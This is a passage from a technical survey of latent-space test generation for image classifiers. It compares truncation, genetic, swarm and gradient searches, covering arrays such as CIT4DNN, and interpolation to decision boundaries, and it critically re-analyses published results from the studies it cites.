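The comparison uses 25 misclassified images per setting. Two assessors saw each image with its original class and decided whether it was a valid example of that class. An accepted image is a true failure because people still give it the label that the classifier missed. In the table, "accepted" is out of 25 images, and "per seed" is the number of accepted images divided by the number of seeds sampled to obtain the 25.

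| Setting | MNIST accepted | MNIST per seed | Fashion accepted | Fashion per seed | CIFAR-10 accepted | CIFAR-10 per seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing, no truncation | 11 | 2.2% | 23 | 5.3% | 13 | 4.7% |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.9 | 12 | 2.3% | 24 | 4.8% | 13 | 5.2% |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.8 | 16 | 3.5% | 25 | 3.5% | 16 | 6.3% |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.7 | 14 | 2.6% | 25 | 3.5% | 15 | 6.0% |
| Mixing, ψ = 0.6 | 20 | 4.4% | 24 | 6.1% | 17 | 10.8% |
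| Mixing, ψ = 0.5 | 17 | 3.8% | 25 | 4.8% | 16 | 13.6% |
| Mixing, adaptive | 15 | 9.3% | 22 | 13.0% | 13 | 5.1% |
| First-flip | 19 | 3.8% | 25 | 26.9% | 16 | 6.0% |

The paper calls the per-seed figure the fault rate. It defines that rate as the share of validated images that the classifier gets wrong, but the printed values match the number of accepted images divided by the number of seeds.

On MNIST, truncation to ψ = 0.6 raises the number of accepted images from 11 to 20 out of 25. A gap that large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test), though this figure doesn't account for 0.6 being the best of several settings. The difference between 20 at ψ = 0.6 and 17 at ψ = 0.5 could easily be chance, as could the rise from 13 to 17 on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, the assessors accepted 23 of 25 images without truncation, which left little room for improvement.

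Diversity fell at the same time. The study measures it with LPIPS, a distance between images based on the features that an image-recognition network extracts. The average distance between accepted MNIST images dropped from 0.194 without truncation to 0.152 at ψ = 0.6. At ψ = 0.9 it was 0.224, higher than without truncation. Since truncation pulls codes together, the higher value is probably noise from averaging over a dozen images.

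The adaptive schedule has the highest diversity on MNIST, 0.252, and needed only 161 seeds to find its 25 images, compared with 504 without truncation. However, each seed may need up to nine images, one for every step of ψ. People look only at the 25 finished images, so using fewer seeds does not save human effort, as Merabishvili and colleagues say it does. People accepted 15 images from the adaptive schedule, 12 of them from rescued seeds, and 20 at ψ = 0.6, so the fixed setting made better use of their time. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive schedule used 255 seeds to get 13 accepted images, almost as many as the 275 needed for 13 without truncation. Fixed truncation at ψ = 0.5 gave 16 accepted images from 118 seeds.

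First-flip search did best on Fashion-MNIST, where 93 seeds gave 25 accepted images. The adaptive schedule found more failures per seed on MNIST, as did fixed truncation at 0.5 or 0.6 on CIFAR-10, although the paper calls first-flip search the most efficient method overall.

Dobler and colleagues' flower paintings suggest one reason why making an image more typical can cause a mistake. The formula in the truncation study uses a single average code, so lowering ψ may weaken the features of the requested class until the classifier changes its answer. Sometimes the new answer will be right, and the assessors' check guards against counting such cases as mistakes. The assessors rejected none of the 25 images on Fashion-MNIST, 6 on MNIST and 9 on CIFAR-10. Truncating towards the average of the seed's own class would probably preserve more labels, but it might also leave fewer changes of answer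 for the search to find.

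## Searching for inputs that the network gets wrong

After fixing the permitted region of the latent space, a tester has to decide how to choose vectors from it. The simplest way is to draw them at random, decode them and keep the images that the classifier gets wrong. A search instead uses the classifier's response to earlier images to choose later ones. This takes more computation per image and doesn't always give better results.

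### SINVAD's genetic search

Kang and colleagues start from a real test image i₀ and look for the closest latent vector whose image gets a different answer from the classifier. Their fitness function for a candidate image i is

$$f(i)=\begin{cases}\infty & \text{if } N(i)=N(i_0)\\ |E(i)-E(i_0)| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where N(i) is the class that the classifier predicts and E(i) is the encoder's latent vector for the image. Lower scores are better. A candidate that leaves the answer unchanged scores infinity, and among the others the one closest to the seed wins.

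The search is a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by selecting, combining and randomly changing them:

1. Encode the test image to get the seed R, which has 400 numbers for MNIST.
2. Create a population by adding random noise to copies of R, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate.
3. Decode each vector into an image, run the classifier and compute the fitness.
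4. Keep the ten vectors with the lowest scores.
5. To make a child, pick two of the ten at random, cut both at the same position, and join the front of one to the back of the other. This is *crossover*.
6. Mutate the child by adding noise.
7. Reset a random selection of the child's coordinates to their values in R.
8. Put the ten survivors and their children into a new population and return to step 3. After a set number of generations, output the best image.

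Kang and colleagues' 2020 description of SINVAD has no step 7. In the later paper, they report that limiting which coordinates change speeds up convergence considerably. This is probably because changing a coordinate that has no influence on the classifier still adds to the distance from the seed, so undoing the change lowers the score without affecting the classifier's output. Noise in 400 coordinates puts the first candidates at a distance of about 20 from the seed, so the search has a lot of distance to remove.

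Anyone who reimplements the algorithm has to settle some details. According to the text, step 6 mutates only the coordinates with the most impact. But the pseudocode, read with the paper's definitions, adds noise only to coordinates that currently equal the seed's, which are the ones that earlier resets restored. The pseudocode also reduces a mutation size when progress stalls, but never uses the reduced value.

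### One generation in numbers

Suppose the latent space has four coordinates, the seed decodes to a 9, and the first coordinate controls how open the loop at the top is. The seed's first coordinate is 0.5, and the classifier outputs "4" when it exceeds 1.2. The search isn't given this rule. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses distances between latent vectors directly, without re-encoding the decoded images.

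| Candidate | Change from the seed | First coordinate | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.2, 0.3, −0.5, 0.4) | 1.7 | 4 | 1.39 |
| B | (0.2, −0.6, 0.9, −0.1) | 0.7 | 9 | ∞ |
| C | (0.9, −0.2, 0.1, −1.5) | 1.4 | 4 | 1.76 |
| D | (−0.8, 1.1, 0.6, 0.3) | −0.3 | 9 | ∞ |

If the search keeps two candidates, A and C survive. Crossover in the middle joins the front half of C to the back half of A, so the child differs from the seed by (0.9, −0.2, −0.5, 0.4), a distance of 1.12. Mutation changes this difference to (1.0, −0.3, −0.3, 0.5) and increases the distance to 1.20. Resetting the second and fourth coordinates to the seed's values leaves a difference of (1.0, 0, −0.3, 0). The child's first coordinate is now 1.5, so the classifier still outputs "4", and the score is 1.04, better than either parent's. If the reset had included the first coordinate, the output would have returned to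 "9" and the child's score would have been infinity.

The best possible score here is just over 0.7, for a vector that differs from the seed only in its first coordinate, which is barely above 1.2. The loop is then just open enough to change the network's answer. SINVAD's fitness function therefore leads the search to images close to the decision boundary, many of which are also ambiguous to people.

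The example also shows a weakness. B and D both score infinity, although B moved towards the boundary and D moved away from it. If no candidate in the first population changes the answer, they all tie and selection is arbitrary. A fitness function based on the gap between two confidences, such as the one Maryam and colleagues use, would rank B above D.

Zhao and colleagues' widening search has the same aim but doesn't use selection. When a batch of vectors fails to change the answer, the search uses no other information from that batch to generate the next one.

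### Hill climbing and other goals

Changing SINVAD's fitness function changes what it searches for. To produce images with a chosen level of surprise t, Kang and colleagues minimise the difference between t and the image's measured surprise. They use hill climbing, which changes a single vector one coordinate at a time. It adds a random number to the coordinate and keeps the change if the score improves. One pass over 400 coordinates takes 400 runs of the classifier.

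Hill climbing suits a score that changes gradually. With the class-change fitness, it would usually get stuck at the start, because changing one coordinate rarely changes the predicted class and every unsuccessful attempt scores infinity. Kang and colleagues used the genetic algorithm for this fitness because it produced smaller changes in their experiments.

They also searched for house-number images on which two classifiers disagree. The fitness function for this search multiplies the latent distance by a factor that falls as one network becomes less confident in the original class and the other becomes more confident in it. If the image has a single correct label, disagreement means that at least one network is wrong, but someone still has to find out which.

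### Following the classifier's uncertainty

Byun and colleagues generate an image for a chosen label instead of starting from a real image. If the classifier gives it a different label, they keep it as an apparent failure, unless its latent vector is too close to one they already have for the chosen label. They repeat this until they have 1,000 apparent failures.

The vector is either drawn at random or found by *particle swarm optimisation*. The swarm is a set of many candidate vectors, each with a position and a velocity. Each candidate moves according to its own course and what the rest of the swarm has found, so the swarm gradually gathers around high-scoring positions. The score combines the classifier's uncertainty with a term that rewards plausible vectors.

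The uncertainty measure comes from *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019), an earlier paper by the same group. It relies on *dropout*, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons to prevent overfitting. If dropout is left on during testing, the classifier gives slightly different answers to the same image on different runs, and the spread of these answers measures its uncertainty. The classifier must therefore run many times on each candidate, instead of once as for an ordinary prediction.

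Uncertainty is only an indirect guide to errors. The swarm's score doesn't depend on whether the classifier's answer matches the requested label, so the search favors images that the classifier is unsure about, even when it classifies them correctly, and passes over images that it gets wrong with high confidence.

### Following the gradient

A tester with access to the classifier's internals can use gradients to calculate which direction to move in the latent space. Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025) did this with a conditional VAE in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*. They tested the method on MNIST and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes.

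The program draws a random latent vector, decodes it with the requested label and runs the classifier on the result. The loss measures how far the classifier's output is from that label. Since the decoder and the classifier are both differentiable, the program can compute how the loss changes with each latent coordinate. It then moves every coordinate by 0.05 in the direction that raises the loss and repeats this 20 times, keeping each coordinate within 0.5 of its starting value.

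With these settings, a coordinate that always moves in the same direction reaches its limit after ten steps. Speth and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. After ten steps, about 67 per cent of the traffic-sign tests were failures whether the limit was 0.5, 0.75 or 1. After 40 steps, the share was 78 per cent with a limit of 0.5 and 97 per cent with a limit of 1.

The method took about 5 milliseconds per test. One traffic-sign classifier failed 76 per cent of 86,000 tests, but the rate varied widely between signs. Speth and colleagues attribute the low rates for "no entry" (2.6 per cent) and "stop" (15.8 per cent) to the signs' distinctive shapes and colours. The rate for "bicycles crossing" was 99.9 per cent. That sign had only 270 training images, and classes with few images tended to fail more often. But the VAE learned from the same few images, so some of these failures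 may be due to badly drawn signs.

### Does search beat random sampling?

Speth and colleagues report that their search found up to 75 times as many failures as random latent sampling on MNIST, and about 10 and 25 times as many on traffic signs. They compared equal numbers of finished tests, but a random test needs only one run of the classifier, while a searched test needs 21, one for each of the 20 steps and one at the end. The last column of the table therefore divides the gain by 21.

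| Classifier | Failures, random | Failures, gradient search | Gain per test | Gain per classifier run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.21% | 14.73% | 70 | 3.3 |
| MNIST, SpinalNet | 0.32% | 23.86% | 75 | 3.6 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 7.78% | 75.87% | 10 | 0.5 |
| GTSRB, spatial transformer | 1.74% | 44.17% | 25 | 1.2 |

For the weaker traffic-sign classifier, random sampling would find about twice as many failures with the same number of classifier runs. Computing gradients takes extra time, so the gains per unit of computing are lower than the last column shows.

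The random baseline was also mild. Speth and colleagues drew each coordinate uniformly from −1 to 1, which keeps vectors closer to the centre than the VAE's bell curve does. A range of about ±1.7 would match the bell curve's variance. On the convolutional traffic-sign classifier, random sampling alone had a failure rate of 18 per cent at ±1.5 and 33 per cent at ±2. Search raised these rates to 84 and 89 per cent, so its gain per test shrinks from tenfold to between three- and fivefold. Some of the additional failures are probably false alarms, since Speth and colleagues warn that vectors far from the centre can decode to unrealistic images.

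Byun and colleagues measured time and had people check the images. They collected 1,000 apparent failures in each of the four settings. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their totals and average checking times, which were 1.7 seconds for an MNIST image and 2 seconds for a Fashion-MNIST image.

| | MNIST, search | MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, search | Fashion-MNIST, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
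| Images generated | 3,324 | 300,256 | 3,617 | 12,128 |
| Share that were apparent failures | 30% | 0.33% | 28% | 8.2% |
| Computing time | 17 min 50 s | 5 min 42 s | 23 min 13 s | 6 min 57 s |
| Valid failures | 310 | 663 | 542 | 687 |
| Computing time per valid failure | 3.5 s | 0.5 s | 2.6 s | 0.6 s |
| Checking time per valid failure | 5.5 s | 2.6 s | 3.7 s | 2.9 s |

Random sampling did better than search on both datasets, whether measured by computing time or by human time. Byun and colleagues conclude that it was more effective and efficient, at least with their fitness function.

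This is consistent with the 75-fold result. By Speth and colleagues' measure, the swarm raised the share of apparent failures on MNIST by a factor of 90. The random baseline was 0.2 to 0.3 per cent in both studies. They reach different conclusions because Byun and colleagues also counted the time each image took and discarded the invalid ones. Speth and colleagues report no human check, so nobody knows how many of their failures would pass one.

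The number of generated images is a poor measure of the swarm's effort. Byun and colleagues' algorithm runs a whole optimisation to produce each vector, so the 3,324 images probably don't include those the swarm tried along the way. Each finished image took about a third of a second on average, compared with about a thousandth for a random one. Speth and colleagues' gradient search generates 10,000 MNIST tests in under 30 seconds, while the swarm would need nearly an hour. A fast search could therefore beat random sampling on computing time and still waste people's time if most of its images were invalid.

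Searching becomes more useful as failures get rarer. On MNIST, failures among random samples would have to be at least seven times rarer before the swarm matched random sampling in computing time per valid failure. On Fashion-MNIST, where the classifier is only 92.71 per cent accurate, failures are so common that there is little need to search. Searching is also useful when the tester wants a failure near a particular image or with a particular wrong answer, which random sampling may take a very long time to produce.

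Random sampling also estimates how often the classifier fails on the generator's output, which a search can't do because it picks images for being difficult. Byun and Rayadurgam report 99.67 per cent accuracy on their random MNIST tests, higher than the classifier's 99.15 per cent on real validation digits, so typical generated digits are easier than real ones. They still save a lot of labour, because people had to check only about 1.5 apparent failures to find each valid one, compared with about 118 real digits for each mistake.

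A directed step without any search can also change many of a classifier's answers. Duan and colleagues compared SINVAD with their own tool, LATTE, which moves a fixed part of the way from the seed's latent code towards the code of an image from another class, without using the classifier's answers to choose the step. From the same 100 MNIST seeds and with the same number of tests, LATTE changed the answer of the classifier LeNet-4 on 2,982 images and SINVAD changed it on 322. Mimicry, which refines its images over many steps, changed it on 2,451 but took more than four times as long as LATTE.

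These counts include every changed answer, whether or not it was a mistake. The result for SINVAD is also suspiciously low, at only 32 per cent of the seeds. In Kang and colleagues' own experiment, the search could turn every digit into at least one other class in 84 per cent of attempts or more. The classifiers differ, but such a large gap suggests that the settings differed too.

### What repeated searches reveal

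Many searches from one class to another show how easily the classifier confuses the two. Kang and colleagues changed SINVAD's fitness function so that a candidate scores infinity unless the classifier assigns it to a chosen target class. They ran 1,000 searches for each pair of MNIST digits and measured the share that succeeded, which they called the *class-escape rate*. About two thirds of searches succeeded overall. The table compares some of the results with the number of real test images that the classifier mislabels in the same way.

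| From → to | Successful searches out of 1,000 | Errors on the real test set |
|---|---|---|
| 8 → 3 | 987 | 3 |
| 9 → 4 | 975 | 6 |
| 4 → 9 | 940 | 7 |
| 0 → 5 | 879 | 0 |
| 3 → 8 | 563 | 0 |
| 0 → 1 | 182 | 0 |
| 7 → 6 | 166 | 0 |

The classifier got only 81 of the 10,000 test images wrong. It made no errors for 50 of the 90 ordered pairs of digits, so the test set gives no way to rank those pairs. The searches separate them clearly. They also show that turning an 8 into a "3" is much easier than turning a 3 into an "8".

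A high escape rate doesn't necessarily mean the classifier is faulty, because the rate also depends on how similar the two digits are. Nobody checked whether the final images still showed the original digit, so a 9 that turned into a proper 4 counted as a success. Kang and colleagues found that the rates roughly match how similar the digits look to people.

To test whether the escape rate also responds to real defects, they deliberately mixed up training labels. They chose three pairs of digits that the classifier rarely confuses, 0 and 1, 2 and 5, and 6 and 7, and trained classifiers with different shares of these labels mixed. For each classifier, they compared the increase in escape rate over its value with clean labels to the ordinary error rate on test images. They repeated the experiment with three pairs of classes from small ImageNet photographs.

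Up to 10 per cent mixing, the escape rate followed the share of mixed labels much more closely than the test error did. On MNIST its correlation with that share was 0.877, against 0.525 for the test error. On the photographs the correlations were 0.829 and 0.454. From 20 per cent mixing onwards the two measures did about equally well, with both correlations above 0.9. The searches can therefore reveal a labelling problem before it causes many errors on the test set.

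This is harder to use in practice because the experiment subtracts the escape rate of a classifier trained on clean labels, which a developer who suspects bad labels doesn't have. Without it, an escape rate of 40 per cent could mean bad labels or just similar classes. The chosen pairs also started with low escape rates, which left plenty of room for a rise. Between 4 and 9 the rate is already 94 per cent or more, so mixed labels could barely raise it, even though people are likely to mislabel these digits.

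Speth and colleagues planted a different fault by mislabelling traffic-sign photographs with bright edges, which made up about 30 per cent of the training set. They then generated 2,000 "no passing" signs to test the resulting classifier. About 1,200 of the images found by the search had bright edges, compared with about 1,000, or half, of the randomly sampled ones. The search did move towards the planted fault, but bright edges were already common without it.

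## Covering the latent space systematically, including its rare regions

A search for failures concentrates on regions where the classifier looks weak, so it can leave large parts of the latent space untested. A tester can instead spread tests across the space to cover many combinations of features, regardless of how the classifier performs on them.

Byun and Rayadurgam proposed measuring that spread by dividing each latent coordinate into sections that are equally probable under the bell curve. Choosing one section for every coordinate defines a cell, and a test set's *coverage* is the share of cells that contain at least one of its encoded images. Eight coordinates with three sections each give 6,561 cells. A collection of 280,000 handwritten digits covered 83.6 per cent of them, while the images of any single digit covered between 14 and 30 per cent.

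The tester can also generate new tests from the empty cells. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl give an example in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, using two coordinates, each divided into ten intervals. They deliberately left 2s and 6s out of a set of 45 digits, which covered 34 of the 100 cells. Points decoded from the empty cells included 2s, 6s and a style of 0 that the set lacked. Better coverage doesn't reliably lead to more failures, though. When they used coverage to pick tests from a large pool, about 7 per cent of the picks for MNIST were failures, compared with 11 per cent of random picks. For networks that steer a car, picking by coverage found roughly two to four times as many failures as random picking.

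Filling every cell is infeasible in a larger space. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, count about 10^81 cells for some of their datasets. They therefore adopt a weaker goal from software testing. For every pair or triple of coordinates, the tests must cover every combination of sections, while the other coordinates can take any values. A set of tests that does this is called a *covering array*.

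### Sixteen tests for five coordinates

Suppose the latent space has five coordinates, and the tester cuts each at −0.674, 0 and 0.674. These are the quartiles of the standard normal distribution, so they divide each coordinate into four equally likely quarters, numbered from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest). Combining the quarters across all five coordinates gives 4^5 = 1,024 cells.

Five coordinates form ten pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of quarters, which makes 160 combinations. Each test covers ten of them, so covering all 160 takes at least 16 tests. Sloane's *A library of over 200 orthogonal arrays* lists an array that does this with exactly 16 tests. In the version below, the row gives the quarter of the first coordinate, the column gives the second, and each entry gives the third, fourth and fifth.

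| | Second: 1 | Second: 2 | Second: 3 | Second: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First: 1** | 1 1 1 | 2 3 4 | 3 4 2 | 4 2 3 |
| **First: 2** | 2 2 2 | 1 4 3 | 4 3 1 | 3 1 4 |
| **First: 3** | 3 3 3 | 4 1 2 | 1 2 4 | 2 4 1 |
| **First: 4** | 4 4 4 | 3 2 1 | 2 1 3 | 1 3 2 |

Every pair of coordinates takes each of its 16 combinations exactly once. Sixteen random draws would miss, on average, about 57 of the 160 combinations across all pairs, and it would take 79 draws to bring the expected number missed below one.

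To turn a test into an image, the tester draws one number from each quarter listed in the test and decodes the resulting vector. For example, the entry in the third row and second column stands for the test 3 2 4 1 2, and one vector that fits it is (0.3, −0.2, 1.1, −0.9, −0.5).

### How CIT4DNN generates tests

Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024), in *CIT4DNN*, turned the coverage measure into a test generator. It works as follows:

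1. Train a VAE on the system's training data and drop the latent coordinates that carry no information. Most of the experiments use a two-stage VAE, with between 8 and 30 coordinates left.
2. Cut each coordinate into 20 equally probable intervals.
3. Choose how common the inputs should be by setting a smallest and a largest distance from the origin. For common inputs, this shell contains 99 per cent of random draws. For the rarest inputs tested, it contains about one draw in 10,000.
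4. Build a covering array for all combinations of three coordinates, leaving out combinations that cannot reach the shell.
5. Draw a vector from each row's cell. If it falls outside the shell, a constraint solver finds a point that lies in both the cell and the shell.
6. Decode the vectors and run two networks trained for the same task. The test counts as revealing a fault if they disagree.

For MNIST, the VAE has nine useful coordinates, which gives 512 billion cells and 672,000 three-coordinate combinations. CIT4DNN covered all the feasible combinations with 14,658 tests. For SVHN, with 30 coordinates, it needed only about twice as many. The tests form an array that doesn't depend on what the coordinates represent, so a tester can reuse it for any dataset whose VAE has the same number of coordinates. Shuffling the array's columns produces another valid array, and therefore new images, with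 almost no extra computation.

The five-coordinate example shows how step 5 affects rare inputs. The vector above has an ordinary norm of 1.55. Suppose the tester wants a norm between 4.09 and 5.22, where about one draw in 200 falls. The first, second and fifth coordinates must stay in the middle quarters, at most 0.674 in size, so the solver has to enlarge the other two. It might return (0.3, −0.2, 3.2, −3.0, −0.5), with a norm of 4.43. In a small latent space, then, a rare input is mostly one with a few extreme values, and this definition leaves out unusual combinations of moderate values, which a person might also call rare.

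The published algorithm builds a second array for vectors unusually close to the origin, but the experiments seem to have used only the outer region. On SVHN there were 29,717 tests for the rarest inputs and 29,702 for common ones, and two arrays should have needed far more tests for the rarest inputs.

### Do rare inputs reveal more faults?

Dola and colleagues tested image classifiers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. They also tested networks that predict an aircraft's heading from TaxiNet's runway pictures, and networks that choose a steering angle from the Udacity driving simulator's camera images. In the last two tasks, the two outputs disagree if they have opposite signs and differ by more than 5 per cent of the output range. The counts are averages over ten runs.

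| Dataset | Common tests | Disagreements | Rarest tests | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14,658 | 768 (5.2%) | 16,073 | 3,145 (19.6%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 17,777 | 4,341 (24.4%) | 18,366 | 4,953 (27.0%) |
| SVHN | 29,702 | 5,537 (18.6%) | 29,717 | 7,320 (24.6%) |
| TaxiNet | 13,504 | 1,739 (12.9%) | 15,446 | 2,626 (17.0%) |
| Udacity | 26,028 | 1,567 (6.0%) | 26,071 | 1,559 (6.0%) |

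Disagreement is nearly four times as frequent among the rarest MNIST tests as among common ones. The increase is much smaller on three of the other datasets, and there is none on Udacity. Dola and colleagues conclude that faults become more common as inputs become less probable.

Nobody checked whether the images that caused the disagreements had one correct answer. The two MNIST classifiers were right on 99.05 and 98.53 per cent of the real test images, so they can disagree on at most 2.4 per cent of those. They disagreed on more than twice that share of the common generated images. The VAE receives no class label, so even some of these common images may be ambiguous between two digits.

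Rare vectors are also more likely to decode into poor images. The researchers found CIT4DNN's images as realistic as random samples from the same VAE, but they compared only common inputs. They expect vectors too far from the center of the latent space to produce inputs unlike the training data, and leave finding the limit to future work. On MNIST, two classifiers disagree more on images from the edge of the latent space. Some of that disagreement may come from a real weakness on unusual handwriting and some from badly drawn images, and the counts don't show how much comes from each.

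*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) objects that CIT4DNN doesn't target the model's weaknesses, and that rare inputs may not expose any. CIT4DNN indeed never uses the network's answers to choose a test, but its speed partly makes up for this. On common MNIST inputs, Dola and colleagues gave SINVAD five hours, in which it found 842 disagreements. CIT4DNN found 671 with one array and 1,339 with two, and it generated the tests for both arrays in 50 seconds. In a moderately rare region, CIT4DNN found more than 50 times as many disagreements as SINVAD, but SINVAD is at a disadvantage there because it starts from ordinary images and tries to stay close to them.

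For common MNIST inputs, random sampling needed 100,000 draws to cover every three-way combination, about seven times as many as CIT4DNN needed. For the rarest inputs, it drew about 1.5 billion vectors in an hour and covered only 88 per cent of the combinations.

Most of that hour was avoidable, because the normal distribution is the same in every direction. A tester can draw an ordinary vector and rescale it to any norm, without discarding any draws. Only 158,000 of the 1.5 billion draws landed in the rare region, and rescaling could have produced as many almost at once. The covering array's one remaining advantage would be that it reached full coverage with a tenth as many vectors, and whether that matters depends on what the coordinates represent.

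### Do the coordinates match visible features?

Covering every pair of coordinates is most useful if one coordinate controls, say, slant and another controls stroke width. Nothing in the bell curve guarantees this. If z follows the standard bell curve, then so does Rz, for any rotation R. Take a decoder G and replace it with

$$G'(z) = G(R^{\top} z)$$

The new decoder produces the same distribution of images, but each of its coordinates is now a mixture of the old ones. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves more generally that unlabelled data alone cannot show which set of independent coordinates contains the true factors. A method that finds them must therefore rely on assumptions about the model and the data.

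The 16 tests above illustrate how a rotation can reduce coverage. Suppose that slant equals the sum of all five coordinates divided by √5. Slant then follows the same bell curve as each coordinate and has the same quartiles. If each quarter is represented by its median (−1.15, −0.32, 0.32 or 1.15), 13 of the 16 tests have a slant in the middle half, two are in the lowest quarter and one is in the highest. Each quarter would get four tests if slant were a coordinate. The single test in the highest quarter can show a strong rightward slant with only one stroke width, so the array misses most pairs of slant and width even though it covers every pair of coordinates.

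In their 2023 paper, Dola and colleagues accept that a coordinate may mix several features and that a feature may be spread over several coordinates. They argue that some cell will contain the feature however the VAE encodes it, because the intervals span the whole space. This is true of the full set of cells, but there are too many to visit, which is why they introduced a covering array. The array visits only a tiny fraction of the cells, so it may miss the one that contains the feature.

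A better defence is that training constrains how a VAE's latent space can be rotated. The encoder does not model correlations between latent coordinates. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, show that this restriction, together with the random sampling in training, makes the decoder locally orthogonal, meaning that small changes to different coordinates alter the image in perpendicular directions of pixel space. This resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by the perpendicular directions in which they vary most. *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) finds the same effect in a simple linear model, where rotation leaves the fit to the data unchanged but alters the quantity that training optimises.

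An arbitrary rotation is therefore unlikely in practice. But the directions that change pixels in perpendicular ways aren't necessarily the ones people would name. For example, widening a loop and thickening a stroke change many of the same pixels, so a VAE could easily combine them.

The evidence on visible features is encouraging but indirect. Dola and colleagues used dSprites, a set of artificial images with known shape, size, rotation and position, to compare two ways of enlarging a test set. One added images with a feature value that the set lacked, such as a new size, and the other added about nine times as many images without any new value. Adding a new value raised the coverage of coordinate triples more than adding the larger number of images in 585 of 750 comparisons. The effect was significant for shape, size, and horizontal and vertical position, but not for rotation, probably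 because squares and ellipses look the same after certain turns.

So latent coverage responds to visible variety. However, that experiment used types of VAE designed to give separate features separate coordinates, and the two-stage VAE in CIT4DNN's main experiments was not designed to do this.

To evaluate CIT4DNN, Dola and colleagues measured three visible properties of MNIST digits, including brightness and orientation, and counted how many combinations of values the tests reached for each pair of properties. They compared it with DeepHyperion-CS, which varies digits using features chosen by people. CIT4DNN's common and rare tests together reached more combinations in under two minutes than DeepHyperion-CS did in an hour. Rare tests alone also reached more than common tests alone, although badly drawn digits can count toward these totals too.

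Variety also increased as Dola and colleagues moved from covering single coordinates to pairs and then triples. But the test set grew too, from hundreds of tests for pairs to more than 14,000 for triples on MNIST, and a larger set would reach more combinations anyway. They did not compare the covering array with the same number of random latent vectors on these visible features, which would show what the array itself contributes.

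## Finding decision boundaries by interpolation and style mixing

Boundary testing runs the classifier to find where the predicted class changes and concentrates tests there, whereas a covering array spreads tests over the latent space without running the classifier. Ordinary software is also tested near its limits. For a function that adds two bounded integers, Weißl and colleagues suggest trying the smallest and largest allowed values, the next value inside each limit and one ordinary value. Combining the five values for each input gives 25 tests. An image classifier has no documented limits, so the tester has to find its boundaries by experiment.

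A *boundary test* is an input for which the classifier gives nearly equal probabilities to two or more classes. If the classifier gives an image 0.49 for "4" and 0.48 for "9", a slight change to the image can switch the answer. Such an image isn't necessarily a failure, because the classifier's answer may still be right, or people may not agree on the digit either.

An *untargeted* search accepts any change of class, while a *targeted* search looks for a change to one chosen class. An untargeted search that starts from a 4 may end at the boundary with 9 nearly every time, so a tester who wants to know how the classifier separates 4 from 7 needs a targeted search. Merabishvili and colleagues say that targeting usually needs fewer samples, because the search only explores the region between two classes. SINVAD's basic fitness function is untargeted, but the version used for the class-escape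 rates is targeted.

### Walking from one image to another

The simplest way to reach a chosen boundary is to walk from one class to the other. Take the latent vector z₀ of a 4 and the latent vector z₁ of a 9, and mix them:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,z_1$$

The vector decodes to the 4 at t = 0 and to the 9 at t = 1. This method is called *linear interpolation*. The same formula also works on pixel values, but a pixel that is white in the 4 and black in the 9 then becomes grey halfway, so the blend shows two faint digits on top of each other. On a good latent path, the open top of the 4 gradually closes instead. Kang and colleagues show an example of each kind side by side, and the intermediate images look more natural on the latent path. Latent interpolation doesn't guarantee natural images, since a straight path between classes may cross regions without real images, and its midpoint lies unusually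 close to the origin.

Binary search quickly finds where the classifier's answer changes along the path. Suppose it switches from "4" to "9" at t = 0.41. The tester first tries the midpoint, t = 0.5, and gets "9", so the switch lies between 0 and 0.5. The next three tests give "4" at 0.25, "4" at 0.375 and "9" at 0.4375, which places the switch between 0.375 and 0.4375. Each test halves the remaining interval, so ten tests narrow it to 1/1,024 of the path. Testing evenly spaced points would take about a thousand runs of the classifier to be as precise.

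The method assumes that the answer changes only once. If it switches to "9" at t = 0.2, back to "4" at 0.3 and to "9" again at 0.6, the answer at the midpoint is "4", so the search discards the half that contains the first change. A tester who wants the earliest change can try 20 evenly spaced points and then repeatedly halve the first interval in which the answer differs. Six halvings narrow that interval to less than a thousandth of the path, for 26 runs in total. This still misses any change that reverses before the next point.

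Locating the boundary precisely along the path doesn't guarantee that the two classes have nearly equal confidence. If the confidence in "9" rises from 0 to 1 within a hundredth of the path, an error of a thousandth changes it by about 0.1. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) therefore stops its binary search only when the two class probabilities differ by less than a small threshold, such as 0.0001. The search can fail if a midpoint falls into a third class, for instance if the classifier labels an image between a 4 and a 7 as "9". An untargeted search would accept the boundary between 4 and 9, but a targeted search for the boundary between 4 and 7 would need a different pair of images.

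### How close SINVAD gets to the boundary

SINVAD's fitness function rewards images that change the classifier's answer and stay close to the seed, which should lead the search to the decision boundary without using the classifier's confidences. Kang and colleagues checked this by measuring the gap between the two highest class probabilities. They generated 10,000 images each for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 200 for ImageNet-32, a version of ImageNet reduced to 32 by 32 pixels.

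| Dataset | Average gap, SINVAD images | Average gap, ordinary test images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.064 | 0.996 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.133 | 0.919 |
| ImageNet-32 | 0.042 | 0.195 |

On MNIST, the classifier is almost certain about an ordinary digit and nearly undecided about a SINVAD image. The effect sizes imply that a random SINVAD image has a smaller gap than a random test image about 99 per cent of the time on MNIST, but only about 78 per cent on ImageNet-32. Kang and colleagues attribute the small gap for ordinary photographs to the images' complexity and the 1,000 possible classes.

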